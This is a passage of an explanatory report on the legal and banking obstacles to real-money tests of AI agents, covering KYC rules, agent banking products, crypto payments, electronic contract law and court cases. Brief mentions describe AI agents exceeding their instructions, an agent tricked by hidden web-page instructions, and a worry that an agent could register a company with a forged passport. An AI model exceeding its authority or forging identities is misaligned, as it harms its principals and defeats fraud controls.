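# Human proxies, legal personhood and banking rules in real-money tests of autonomous AI

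## What is a real-money test of an AI, and why does it need people?

In a real-money test, an AI agent spends real money and tries to earn more from real customers. An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. A chatbot would draft a letter to a supplier, while an AI agent would also send it, read the reply, place the order and then work on the price list. In law, "agent" has an older and narrower meaning. It refers to a person who acts with another's authority, such as a shop manager who orders stock for the owner. The AI agent typically gets a budget and a small business to run, and is scored on how much money it has at the end.

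In a simulated test, by contrast, the customers, suppliers and money exist only in software, so nobody has to own or owe anything. When the money is real, someone must be the bank's account holder, the customer that suppliers bill, and the taxpayer. An AI agent cannot be any of these, and it cannot do physical work such as carrying boxes. People therefore take part in every real-money test, including those whose organisers describe the AI as running the business with little or no human help.

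A plan from July 2026 shows how loosely people use such descriptions. Skyfall AI, a startup, wants to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it. Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, quotes the startup's website, which advertises AI agents that "can run a company on their own". He also relays a Forbes report that the AI would oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations while gradually reducing human involvement. These claims differ, because a company that an AI runs on its own has no human involvement left to reduce. In either case, the buyer will be Skyfall, not its software.

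### Suleyman's test and its exception for people

The best-known proposal for a real-money test comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI. In 2023 he argued that the Turing test, which a machine passes if people exchanging text with it cannot tell it is a machine, was no longer informative, and that a better test would measure what an AI can get done. His "modern Turing test" gives an AI $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, expected the AI to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing with "minimal oversight". A human would still have to "approve various points, open a bank account, actually sign on the dotted line", though the AI would do all the work.

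Two of the three tasks in the sentence are more or less chores. Signing a contract that the AI has negotiated is a formality if the person adds nothing except a name. Opening a bank account takes no commercial judgement either, although the person who does it lends the business an identity and takes on duties that last as long as the account.

Approving is different because whoever approves can also refuse, and someone who can refuse products, prices or contracts helps run the business. Suppose the AI proposes twelve products, the human approver rejects eleven, and the twelfth makes the million. Read literally, Suleyman's wording would count this as a pass, since the human only approved various points. He surely had a lighter role in mind, perhaps an approver who intervenes only when a step looks dangerous or illegal. But he doesn't say how many points a human may approve, which ones, or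 what the AI should do after a refusal, and those details determine how much of the result can be credited to the AI.

He pictured people staying involved even after an AI passed the test. The same article describes a successful AI doing everything a company does "with only a small team of human managers to oversee, double-check, implement", and calls such systems semi-autonomous.

Suleyman's test needs hardly any physical help from people, because he chose a business that an AI can run from a screen. In a Marketplace interview, *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he described how the AI would research what people like, contact a manufacturer, perhaps in China, settle the price and the blueprint, and have the goods dropshipped, which means that the supplier sends them straight to the buyer. That chain involves plenty of human labour,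 but the AI buys it at the market price, as any merchant would, so it is a business expense and hardly counts as help.

### How the exception dropped out

Retellings of the test soon left out the human. An early news report, Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, covers the product idea, the business plan, the manufacturers and the listing without mentioning anyone who approves or signs. Next Big Idea Club's *The Coming Wave*, a first-person summary of Suleyman's book, describes the AI making a million dollars on the internet "on its own". *Book review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the test from the book but cuts the passage on bank accounts down to a few words in brackets.

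That review includes Suleyman's forecast that an AI would pass with "a few minor human interventions" within a year, and "probably fully autonomously within three to five years". The later prediction is puzzling if read literally, because the law requires somebody to hold the bank account however capable the AI becomes. Either Suleyman expected the law to change in the meantime or, more likely, he did not count a signature as an intervention. That reading is reasonable, but it means that an AI could pass "fully autonomously" while a human still signs things for it.

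In January 2026 Suleyman posed the test again in a post on the social network X: "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, reported the post on 6 January, and telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* reproduces the wording. He dropped the retail platform, the deadline and the human who approves and signs, and added the word "legally", presumably to rule out fraud and theft. An AI agent that must keep within the law has to trade through an account that somebody lawfully holds, under contracts that somebody can lawfully make, so the test still needs a person even though the post doesn't mention one.

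A claim that an AI has already passed the test shows how much can depend on that person. Suleyman discussed the test on a podcast in December 2025, and one of his interviewers wrote up the conversation in a newsletter, Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*. The write-up cites Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey released on X in 2024, as proof that an AI can pass. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, it promoted a joke cryptocurrency, and the value of its crypto wallet rose above $1 million. The newsletter describes the wallet as "held by Truth Terminal" but does not say who controlled the wallet's keys, who could move the coins, or whether anybody read the posts before they went out. Without those facts, the case shows that a wallet associated with a chatbot became valuable, but not that an AI earned a million dollars autonomously.

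### Legal persons and human proxies

The software cannot hold the wallet or bank account itself because it is not a legal person. A legal person is a human being or an organisation that the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings have this standing from birth, and a company gets it when an official registers it under company law.

Software lacks legal personhood because ordinary commercial law contains no rule that confers it on a program. The law treats a program as something that somebody owns or licenses, like a cash register. Legal personhood doesn't depend on intelligence. A company has it despite having no mind apart from the people who act for it, and so does a newborn baby, who can own a house. An AI agent may draft a better supply contract than the shop's solicitor and still be unable to be a party to it. If the agent orders a thousand umbrellas and the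 money runs out, the wholesaler cannot sue the agent and will look for a person or company named on the order.

That person or company is the human proxy, which acts in its own name to do what the AI agent cannot lawfully or physically do. A company can be a human proxy because people sign on its behalf. In law, the budget, the shop and the profit belong to the proxy, as do the tax bill and the debts. Journalists and organisers talk of the AI's budget, shop and profit, which is harmless as shorthand but misleading if taken literally.

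### Four roles, and the help that comes first

"Human help" covers very different things, and the example of a small shop can show the differences. The shop's manager, who represents the AI agent, is never there and runs everything by telephone.

The landlord will not accept a voice on the telephone, so the manager's aunt signs the lease in her own name. She has a legal role, which means lending a name, an identity or a signature. A student who stocks the shelves and serves customers has a physical role, which means helping with bodily work. A friend who used to work in the trade reviews the weekly order and removes whatever he thinks will not sell. He has a decision role, which covers anyone who chooses, advises, approves or vetoes. When the till is empty and the wholesaler is due payment, the manager's father pays. He has a rescue role, which covers anyone who repairs a failure, absorbs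 a loss or, if things get bad enough, stops the whole business.

Before any of this, somebody registered the business, opened its bank account, bought the till and showed the manager how the ordering system works. This is set-up help, which covers everything people provide before a test starts, usually including accounts, payment cards, software tools and a registered company. Because it is defined by its timing, it can overlap with any of the roles. The aunt's signature on the lease, for example, is both a legal role and set-up help. Set-up help is the easiest kind to forget because nobody has started keeping a record yet, but it can affect the results, just as the choice of street largely determines who the shop's customers are.

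The roles are names for acts, and one person can slip from one to another without noticing. If the aunt reads the lease and refuses to sign because she thinks the rent is too high, she has stopped lending her name and started making decisions. The student who moves the crisps next to the door because they sell better there has also made a decision. Suleyman's list obscures this by treating a decision role and a legal role as the same sort of contribution, when in practice one person may well perform both. The list also omits rescue, and Suleyman does not say whether the AI's owners could top up the account and let it carry on if it lost the $100,000 in the second week.

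Some forecasters specified more carefully what people may do in such a test. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, one user turned Suleyman's test into a question with written rules, *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*. The AI may hire people, contract with them or use volunteers, but it must be "the final decision-maker", so people may advise it but not overrule it. For instance, it can employ a designer as long as the AI itself judges whether the design is good enough to sell, or approves the process by which others judge it. The system's owners may carry out acts that the law reserves for human beings.

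This is a real improvement on "approve various points", but two difficulties remain. If the AI always follows a person's advice, it is hard to tell whether that person is advising it or directing it. The rules also accept a credible media article, a research paper or a company blog post as proof of a pass, so the company that ran the test could use its own account of how little its staff did as proof.

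### What "with little human help" could mean

Writers have used "minimal oversight", "a few minor human interventions", "on its own" and "autonomously" to describe what is supposedly one test. The first two phrases refer to an amount of human involvement without specifying how it is measured. One could count the times a person stepped in, add up the hours people spent, or try to judge how much their choices mattered, and the results can differ greatly. A proxy who signs forty supplier forms unread has stepped in forty times without making a choice, while a colleague who says once, in passing, that the umbrellas are a bad idea may have saved the business.

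We cannot tell from the profit figure which of these happened. A similar problem arose with the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that toured Europe and America for about 85 years in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Sarah O'Connor retells its story in *AI and the new Mechanical Turk* (2026), a column in The Straits Times. Crowds saw good chess and credited the machine, but a small human player was hiding inside. Finding the player would have been enough to show that the machine wasn't playing by itself. In a real-money test, finding a person proves very little, because the law guarantees that someone is involved, and they may be making the decisions or only carrying out the AI's instructions. What, then, does an organiser mean by saying that an AI ran a business "with little human help", and how could an outsider check the claim?

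## Why can an AI not hold a bank account?

A US bank may open an account only for a customer it can identify, and that customer must be a human or an organisation. The two most relevant regulations target money laundering and do not mention AI, but they require information that any person or company has and a program lacks.

Suppose an organiser wants an AI agent to run an online umbrella shop. She has registered a company, which now needs an account. Before a bank or payment company opens one, it must verify the customer's identity through a know-your-customer (KYC) check.

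### What the bank must learn about its customer

The federal regulation 31 CFR 1020.220, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR), sets out banks' basic duties. Before opening an account, a bank must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. Americans must give a taxpayer number, but foreigners can give a passport number instead. The bank must then verify this information within a reasonable time, for example against an unexpired driving licence or passport with a photograph.

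An AI agent could give a name, but it has no date of birth, home or taxpayer number, so it cannot apply as an individual. The regulation's other type of customer is "a person other than an individual", such as a corporation, partnership or trust, and an AI agent is none of these.

The umbrella company can meet the identification requirements because it has a name, a place of business and a tax number, and a company does not need a date of birth. The bank can verify it from its articles of incorporation or a business licence, or by consulting public databases and other banks. The bank must look into the individuals who have authority over the account, such as its signatories, only if these methods fail. Taken alone, this regulation would therefore let a company through without the bank checking any human being, and an AI agent with the company's papers could supply everything the bank needed.

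### The people behind the company

A second regulation, 31 CFR 1010.230 (eCFR, *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*), closes that gap. A beneficial owner is a human being who ultimately owns or controls a company. The bank must identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company, as well as one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" it, such as a chief executive or treasurer.

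FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance from a council of US bank regulators for the examiners who inspect banks, gives a range of one to five beneficial owners per company. There is always one person who controls the company, plus anyone who owns at least a quarter of it, which can be up to four people or nobody. If the organiser divided the umbrella company equally among ten friends, the bank would have no owner to identify but would still have to identify a manager. Putting the shares into a trust for the AI agent's benefit would not remove the need for a person either, because the trustee would then count as the owner.

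This regulation exempts some customers, such as banks and publicly traded companies, which other regulators oversee. A small company set up for a test will rarely qualify for an exemption.

The bank verifies each beneficial owner much as it would verify an individual customer, though a photocopy of the passport is enough. Whoever opens the account for the company must also certify, to the best of their knowledge, that the information about its owners is accurate. The regulation requires an individual to do this, so an AI agent can enter the owners' names on the form but cannot certify them.

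The controlling individual is harder to name, because in a real-money test the AI agent controls, manages and directs the business, or at least the organisers hope to show that it does. The organiser can probably still name herself truthfully, because she remains responsible for work she delegates. A chief executive who leaves every decision to her staff still answers for them and can take the work back, and an organiser who can switch the AI agent off is in the same position. A stranger who rented out his name and had no power over the business would fit the definition badly. So whoever holds this legal role also holds a decision role, even if she never exercises it, and an organiser who announces that no human had any control over the company may be contradicting what she told her bank.

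Recent changes have reduced the paperwork but left that requirement in place. On 13 February 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, stopped requiring banks to check a company's beneficial owners again each time an existing customer opens another account. Banks must still check them when a company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants 'exceptive relief' from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026). On 17 November FinCEN proposed writing this relief into the regulation. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status where other risk factors warrant it. It would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer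 identification number, which the tax authority issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number, as a substitute for that number. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

A separate set of rules once required most small US companies to report their beneficial owners to the government. The Trump administration has dropped most of that reporting, but banks must still find out who their customers are (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*).

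### Watch lists and later monitoring

The bank must also check whether the customer is on the government's lists of known or suspected terrorists, and screen for further names under sanctions law. An AI agent's name would match nothing on these lists, but that result would be useless because a sanctioned arms dealer could run any number of AI agents, each under a new name. The bank needs the names of the company and the people behind it.

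The bank's checks continue for as long as the account is open. The programme rules in eCFR require banks to conduct "ongoing monitoring to identify and report suspicious transactions" and to keep their information on customers and beneficial owners up to date. If three hundred payments from abroad reach the umbrella shop in one night, the bank may want an explanation. The AI agent could well draft the best answer, since it has read all the orders, but the bank will treat the answer as the company's and hold the company to it. The bank must also keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes, so the organiser's details will stay on file long after a test of a few months ends.

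Even a properly verified customer may not be free to let software operate the account. Pape's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026) reports that speakers at a banking conference warned that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, moved to keep outside AI agents from directly accessing customers' accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, argued that unrestricted access would endanger both clients and the bank, according to Faridi's *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (2026). The bank blocked some services that let agents in with a customer's own login. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays an Axios report, which Reuters could not immediately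 verify, that some agents had apparently gone beyond their instructions. An organiser who gives an AI agent her password may therefore lose the connection during a test.

### Europe, card issuers and payment processors

The European Union's rules are similar. Banks there must identify the human beings who own or control a company, again with a threshold of about 25%. The main difference is that EU banks turn to senior managers only when no owner can be found, whereas US banks need one controlling individual in every case. German law calls the manager named in this way a "fictitious beneficial owner", and Stripe's *Beneficial owners according to the Money Laundering Act* includes a part on registering one. Only the ownership is fictitious. The person registered is real, typically a managing director, so software cannot fill the role.

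A shop also needs a way to take card payments, and payment processors make their own checks. Stripe's *Upcoming requirements updates* shows that Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, verifies its customers' identities and how a company's ultimate owners and directors are related to it. The organiser may have to prove her identity to the bank, the processor and a card issuer in turn. Naive, which sells a reusable identity check for AI-run businesses, complains that every meaningful step an AI agent takes in the real world is "gated on someone who passed KYC". It lists company filings, tax numbers, bank accounts, payment cards and electronic signatures. Naive has a commercial interest in this claim, but the regulations support it for accounts and cards.

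### Can AI agents "now open" bank accounts?

In April 2026 Meow, a US financial technology company, announced in *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026) that an AI agent can apply for an account, complete the KYC check, get approval, issue cards and pay contractors. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* went a little further, describing a service with "no human required to initiate any action". Meow is not a bank, and its partners Grasshopper Bank and Cross River Bank hold the accounts.

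Archetype is one of Meow's investors. In its article *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), a partner at the firm types one instruction and watches an AI agent read Meow's documentation and work through the application. He has nothing to do until the verification documents come up, which he has to sign off himself. Despite its headline, the article says, "The agent isn't the legal account holder." The holder is still the human or the verified company, because US banking law requires it. This concession deserves some weight, since an investor has every reason to make the product sound revolutionary.

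The human step is short. A founder photographs an identity document, takes a selfie, and enters a Social Security number and a home address. Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, collects all this on the founder's device. The AI agent receives only a reference code, a pass or fail result, and the time. *Founder Identity Verification* (Crawford, 2026) gives two reasons for keeping the data away from the model: the bank must control how the check is done, and a language model's context, the text it is working from, is a poor place to store secrets. Foreign founders can enter an individual taxpayer identification number instead of a Social Security number, though FinCEN's November proposal could well end that option.

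Crawford calls this "the single human-touch moment" in the process, but Meow's other documents describe other steps that involve people. Its developer guide requires each business to name a primary representative, who acts as signer, and every beneficial owner needs an identity check too. The representative must accept the account agreements through a web link, and reviewers may ask for further evidence, such as a lease or a utility bill. Applications submitted through an AI agent get the same review as any others, according to Meow's *How do I open a bank account using an AI agent* (2026).

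In another respect, a person may have less to do than Crawford suggests. Meow's developer guide says that a representative can verify their identity personally through a link, or whoever holds the access key can submit the representative's data. It also warns that anyone with the link to the agreements can accept them for the business. An AI agent with the key, the link and its founder's Social Security number could apparently complete most of the application without the founder taking part. However, Meow's *How do I handle beneficial ownership for joint ventures* says that each owner must complete the check independently through Plaid. The two pages may describe different channels. Either way, the identity being checked is a human's, even if an agent submits the data.

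The human's role is even harder to see with repeat customers. Once Meow has verified a founder, it reuses the result for the founder's later companies and does not ask for another selfie. Someone who watched only the second application might see an AI agent open an account with almost no human involvement, because the founder would have completed the identity check months earlier, as part of the human help with setup.

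An AI agent can therefore open a bank account in the sense of completing the procedure, but not in the sense of becoming the account holder. An assistant who fills in the forms for her employer has likewise opened an account without having one herself. Banks have long allowed this. Under Increase's *Bank Account Agreement*, for example, the customer "or someone you authorize to act on your behalf" may complete the opening procedure, and the bank then asks for the account holder's name and address. An AI agent now does the assistant's job. Meow accepts this division in *What Compliance Implications Come With Letting an AI Agent Operate a Business*, which says that the verified business is always the account holder and is responsible for everything that happens on the account, while AI agents act as its delegates.

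Meow's product does save labour. Suleyman left opening the bank account to a human, and Meow has reduced that task to a few minutes with a phone camera. But if the umbrella shop overdraws its account, the bank will still seek repayment from the company, and perhaps from the organiser if she has given a personal guarantee.

### Cards and delegated spending

Most tests don't require the AI agent to have a bank account. The organiser can give it a virtual card, which is a card number with no physical card, linked to an account that she or her company already has. She might set a limit of $500 a month and restrict the card to one supplier. A prepaid card works similarly, except that the AI agent can spend only the fixed sum she has loaded onto it. In both cases the AI agent, like an employee with a company card, chooses what to buy with somebody else's money.

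An account's settings matter a good deal when judging a test. Meow's press release describes AI agents issuing cards, sending payments and managing the account "all autonomously", but Crawford's launch article explains that by default they cannot move money without a person's approval, which can be given by text message. The account holder can switch bank transfers and card spending on or off separately, and cap each transaction and the daily total. According to Archetype, the controls range from full autonomy to human approval of payments.

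Two organisers could therefore use the same product and run very different tests. One loads $1,000, turns approvals off and leaves the agent alone. The other gets a message before every payment and refuses a third of them. Both could report that an AI agent managed the shop's money through its own account, though the second organiser has been choosing the shop's purchases. Spending limits can also hide an agent's mistakes, since a cap of $50 per transaction can block a ruinous order without anyone noticing that the agent tried to place it. And if the organiser tops up an empty card, she has gone from filling a legal role to rescuing the shop.

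### Know your agent

Card limits protect the account holder, but they do not help a merchant who receives an order from an unfamiliar program. The program may be a customer's authorised assistant or a thief's. "Know your agent" schemes are meant to let merchants and banks tell the difference. At a forum in September 2026, Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments group Ant, put the questions this way: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" (reported in Gordon 2026, *Know your agent*).

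Two of Bian's three questions are about the person or company behind the AI agent, and the third mainly connects a particular piece of software to them. This suggests that the agent is not itself a customer, even though the name invites a comparison with know-your-customer checks.

In a typical scheme, the AI agent keeps a private cryptographic key, which is a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. A merchant sends the agent a random message, the agent signs it with the private key, and the merchant uses the public key to check the signature. This proves only that the merchant is dealing with the same software as before. A register must then link the public key to a verified owner, and preferably to a statement of what the owner has allowed, such as purchases of up to $200 from office suppliers. One small project has instructions on ClawHub, a site that distributes add-ons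 for AI agents. The agent signs a challenge with its key and then sends a registration link to its human owner, who completes the process with a palm scan.

These schemes are still young. *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026), a June article in the trade publication PYMNTS, reported that the means of verifying AI agents and their authority had not kept pace with interest in them. In September Ant's international payments arm began working with Mastercard and Visa on a common framework, so that a card network or marketplace could recognise an AI agent approved elsewhere. Gordon also quotes an International Monetary Fund note, according to which payment systems depend on predictable rules and "clear accountability structures", while an AI agent may respond differently to the same prompt. A register can show a merchant whom to pursue if this causes a loss, but it cannot make the software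 itself answerable.

### Crypto wallets and the x402 protocol

An AI agent can control money without an identity check by using a cryptocurrency wallet, which is essentially a private key. Software generates the key, computes an address from it, and can receive coins at that address within seconds. To spend them, it signs a transfer with the key, and the network accepts the signature regardless of who or what produced it. None of this requires a form or a date of birth, and an AI agent can do it all by itself.

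x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, turns such a wallet into a means of everyday payment between programs. Its name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved decades ago and hardly anyone used. An AI agent requests something from a website, perhaps a weather forecast. The site replies with code 402, a price and an address for the money. The AI agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin, which is a crypto token whose issuer promises to redeem it for a fixed amount of ordinary money, typically one dollar. It then sends the request again with the payment attached. The site confirms the payment, often through an intermediary, and delivers the forecast. The AI agent needs neither an account with the site nor a card.

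Controlling a wallet does not make an AI agent the legal owner of the coins in it, which presumably belong to whoever supplied them or operates the agent. Whoever runs the computer can often copy the key, so a wallet like Truth Terminal's may have had more than one controller. A person also usually supplies the first coins. Some developers deliberately tie the wallet to a person. Under the instructions in Billions Network's *verified-agent-identity*, an AI agent without a crypto identity must create one and link it to a human owner before it builds an x402 payment.

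Identity checks return when the coins have to be converted into bank money, because companies that exchange or store crypto for customers run checks like a bank's. BitGo, which holds digital assets for clients in the United States and the European Union, requires users to pass KYC before they can use its products, according to its *Complete Know Your Customer (KYC) Verification*. Businesses must also list their beneficial owners and controlling persons, according to its *Complete Know Your Business (KYB) Verification*.

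In June 2026 FinCEN and four other US agencies proposed extending the same duties to companies that issue stablecoins. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), which was open for comment until 21 August, would carry out a law that treats approved issuers as financial institutions and requires them to identify their customers. An issuer's customers don't necessarily include everyone who holds its tokens, so two AI agents could probably keep paying each other without being identified. To redeem tokens with the issuer for dollars, an agent would have to go through a customer whom the issuer could identify.

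A business could avoid conversion altogether only if everyone it dealt with took stablecoins. That may work for an AI agent that buys data and computing time from other programs and sells them a report. The umbrella shop would struggle, because its wholesaler probably wants a bank transfer and a company name for the invoice, the tax office requires dollars, and most shoppers expect to pay by card. To accept cards, the shop needs a payment processor, which will ask who owns the company.

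## Can an AI sign a contract or own a company?

An AI agent can form a binding contract, but the parties to it are the people or companies on either side. If the umbrella shop's AI agent emails a wholesaler and agrees to buy a thousand umbrellas at $4 each, the wholesaler has a contract with the company that runs the shop, even if nobody at that company knew about the order until the umbrellas arrived. An AI agent can also fill in the forms that create a company, but it cannot own one, because a share in a company is property and only a legal person can hold property.

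### Contracts made by software

US law addressed this problem long before language models, because companies already let their computers order from one another. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer transactions without an individual reviewing them. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program and a person can also form a contract if the person takes an action, such as pressing a "buy" button, that she is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the deal. Ordinary contract law determines the terms. The Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions* (2000) reproduces these rules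 word for word, and Ohio's version, available on the legal database Trellis, differs only trivially.

A contract normally requires both sides to intend to be bound, but the law doesn't attribute intentions to programs. According to the drafters' official comment, the intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine". In their example, a carmaker's computer orders parts under preset rules and the supplier's computer confirms the order. No human looks at the order, but the carmaker showed its intention when it set up the computer to buy parts.

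That works well for a rule such as "order 500 when stock falls below 100". It fits less well when an AI agent is told only to run a profitable umbrella shop and later decides to rent a market stall, which nobody at the company intended. The drafters acknowledged in their comment that programs might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition if so. Courts would probably hold the company to the rental, because employers who give human managers vague instructions usually can't escape the managers' contracts by saying they hadn't thought of them.

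Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* in the U.S. Code), a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The software vendor TinyFish points out in its newsletter that the statute does not define when a machine's action is attributable to someone. In most real-money tests attribution is easy, because the organiser started the agent and gave it the company's email account and card. It would be harder if a stranger tricked the agent into placing an order by hiding instructions in a web page, or if the agent dealt with a supplier under a name it had made up.

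The model act defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign, so a click on "I agree" can qualify. When an AI agent clicks, the signature can only be that of the person or company using it. Some documents must also be notarised. The act lets notaries work electronically, but they must still confirm the signer's identity, so an AI agent that needs a notarised document must find a human to appear before the notary.

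The act also treats human and machine mistakes differently. A shopper who types 100 instead of 10 while dealing with a shop's AI agent can cancel if the agent gave her no chance to correct the error. She must tell the shop promptly, return the goods, and not have benefited from them. The shop's owner has no matching right if the agent quotes $4 for a $40 umbrella, and has to rely on the general law of mistake, which tends to help only if the customer knew or should have known that the price was wrong.

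### Why a program is not an agent in law

Despite the name, an electronic agent is not an agent in law. The comment to the model act calls it a tool and says that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* explains that an agency relationship needs two legal persons, a principal who gives authority and an agent who acts on it. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of US case law that judges often follow, accordingly concludes that "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". It groups programs with animals and inanimate objects, as instruments of whoever uses them.

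Powell notes that the Restatement qualifies this classification with "at present". He argues that its drafters were thinking only of simple automated programs, and that the law should recognise systems that can cope with unplanned events as persons. He may be right about the drafters, but his proposal would change the law, and US courts have not adopted it.

There is a case for not treating AI agents as agents in law. A legal agent owes its principal a fiduciary duty, which Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* describes as one of the highest standards of care in law. A shop owner, for example, can sue a human manager who takes a bribe from the wholesaler. The paper *AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI agents cannot fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and that the threat of liability does not deter them. It also questions whether an AI agent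 has a single principal, since its trainers, hosts, developers and users all shape its behaviour.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* reaches the opposite conclusion about OpenClaw, software that lets AI agents work for a user around the clock. The commentary lists three elements of agency: somebody delegates a goal, the agent chooses the method, and the consequences fall on whoever delegated. OpenClaw fits all three. But the commentary draws on the civil-law tradition and omits the US requirement that an agent be a person, which a program does not meet.

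The dispute makes little practical difference to the wholesaler, since the user is bound on either view. It could matter when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. When a human manager with a secret limit of $500 orders $5,000 of stock, the owner must pay if the wholesaler reasonably believed that the manager had authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority. If the AI agent is only a tool, it has no authority to exceed, and the order is the company's. A court that applied the rule for human agents to an AI agent would probably also bind the company, because the wholesaler cannot see the limit in the agent's prompt.

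In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), law professor Desai and computer scientist Riedl think it a mistake to apply agency law directly to software. They use it as a list of problems for engineers to solve, partly through the interfaces programs use to make requests of each other. This approach is useful to an organiser because telling the agent in its prompt not to spend over $500 may not protect her from the wholesaler's claim for payment if it spends more. A card that declines larger payments prevents the purchase, at least if the wholesaler wants payment first.

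### Air Canada's chatbot and B2C2's trading program

Two court decisions show who is held responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

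Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It saw no difference between a chatbot and any other part of the website. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

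This was a small claim, and the decision does not bind other courts. The tribunal based it on negligent misrepresentation rather than contract, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate and that Moffatt had relied on them. An AI-run shop can therefore owe a customer money for bad information even if its AI agent never agreed to a contract.

*Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) was a contract case and involved much larger sums. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, where the trading firm B2C2 traded through a program that no human supervised. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut its exchange off from outside market data, and most of the offers on it disappeared. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price for when data was short: 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. That was roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04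 bitcoin. Quoine's software was closing out the positions of two customers who had borrowed to trade, and it bought ether for them at B2C2's fallback price, the only one available. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a fundamental mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. But B2C2 had traded through a program, which could not know anything, so a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote it. They looked to him because the program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. He had not set the fallback price to exploit someone's mistake, so the trades stood, and Quoine had broken its own terms by reversing them. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would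 have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of such trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

The majority's method would be awkward to apply to an AI agent built on a language model, because no programmer chose the price of the umbrellas, the model's developer has never heard of the shop, and the organiser may have written only a page of general instructions. A court would have to look elsewhere for evidence of what a person knew, perhaps to what the organiser saw in the agent's logs before the sale. An organiser who reads the logs closely might then find it harder to keep the profit from a customer's mistake than one who never reads them.

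Neither decision lets a company avoid responsibility by blaming its software, and some owners accept the cost without disputing it. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who built an online company with AI tools and honoured the prices that the software had misquoted to customers. In a real-money test, he would be playing a rescue role if he covered the difference from his own pocket. The AI agent's accounts would then show sales at the proper price, and the result would not reflect its error.

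### Forming a company, step by step

Most organisers will want a company, rather than themselves, to be liable for such losses. The simplest form in the United States is the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, do not normally have to pay its debts.

Someone must first act as the company's legal organiser by signing and filing a short document with a state office. State statutes give this power to "persons". The organiser doesn't have to own the company and is often an employee of a firm that forms companies for a fee. An AI agent can write and submit the document, but a person has to sign it. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against financial secrecy, says in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) that most if not all countries require a person only implicitly. In Britain, for example, applicants must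 give the name and address of each initial shareholder. He worries that an AI agent could supply a false name and a forged passport image where registration is entirely online. Such a filing might well succeed, but it would be fraudulent, and the law would still not recognise the agent as a shareholder. Britain has since made this harder by requiring new directors to verify their identity.

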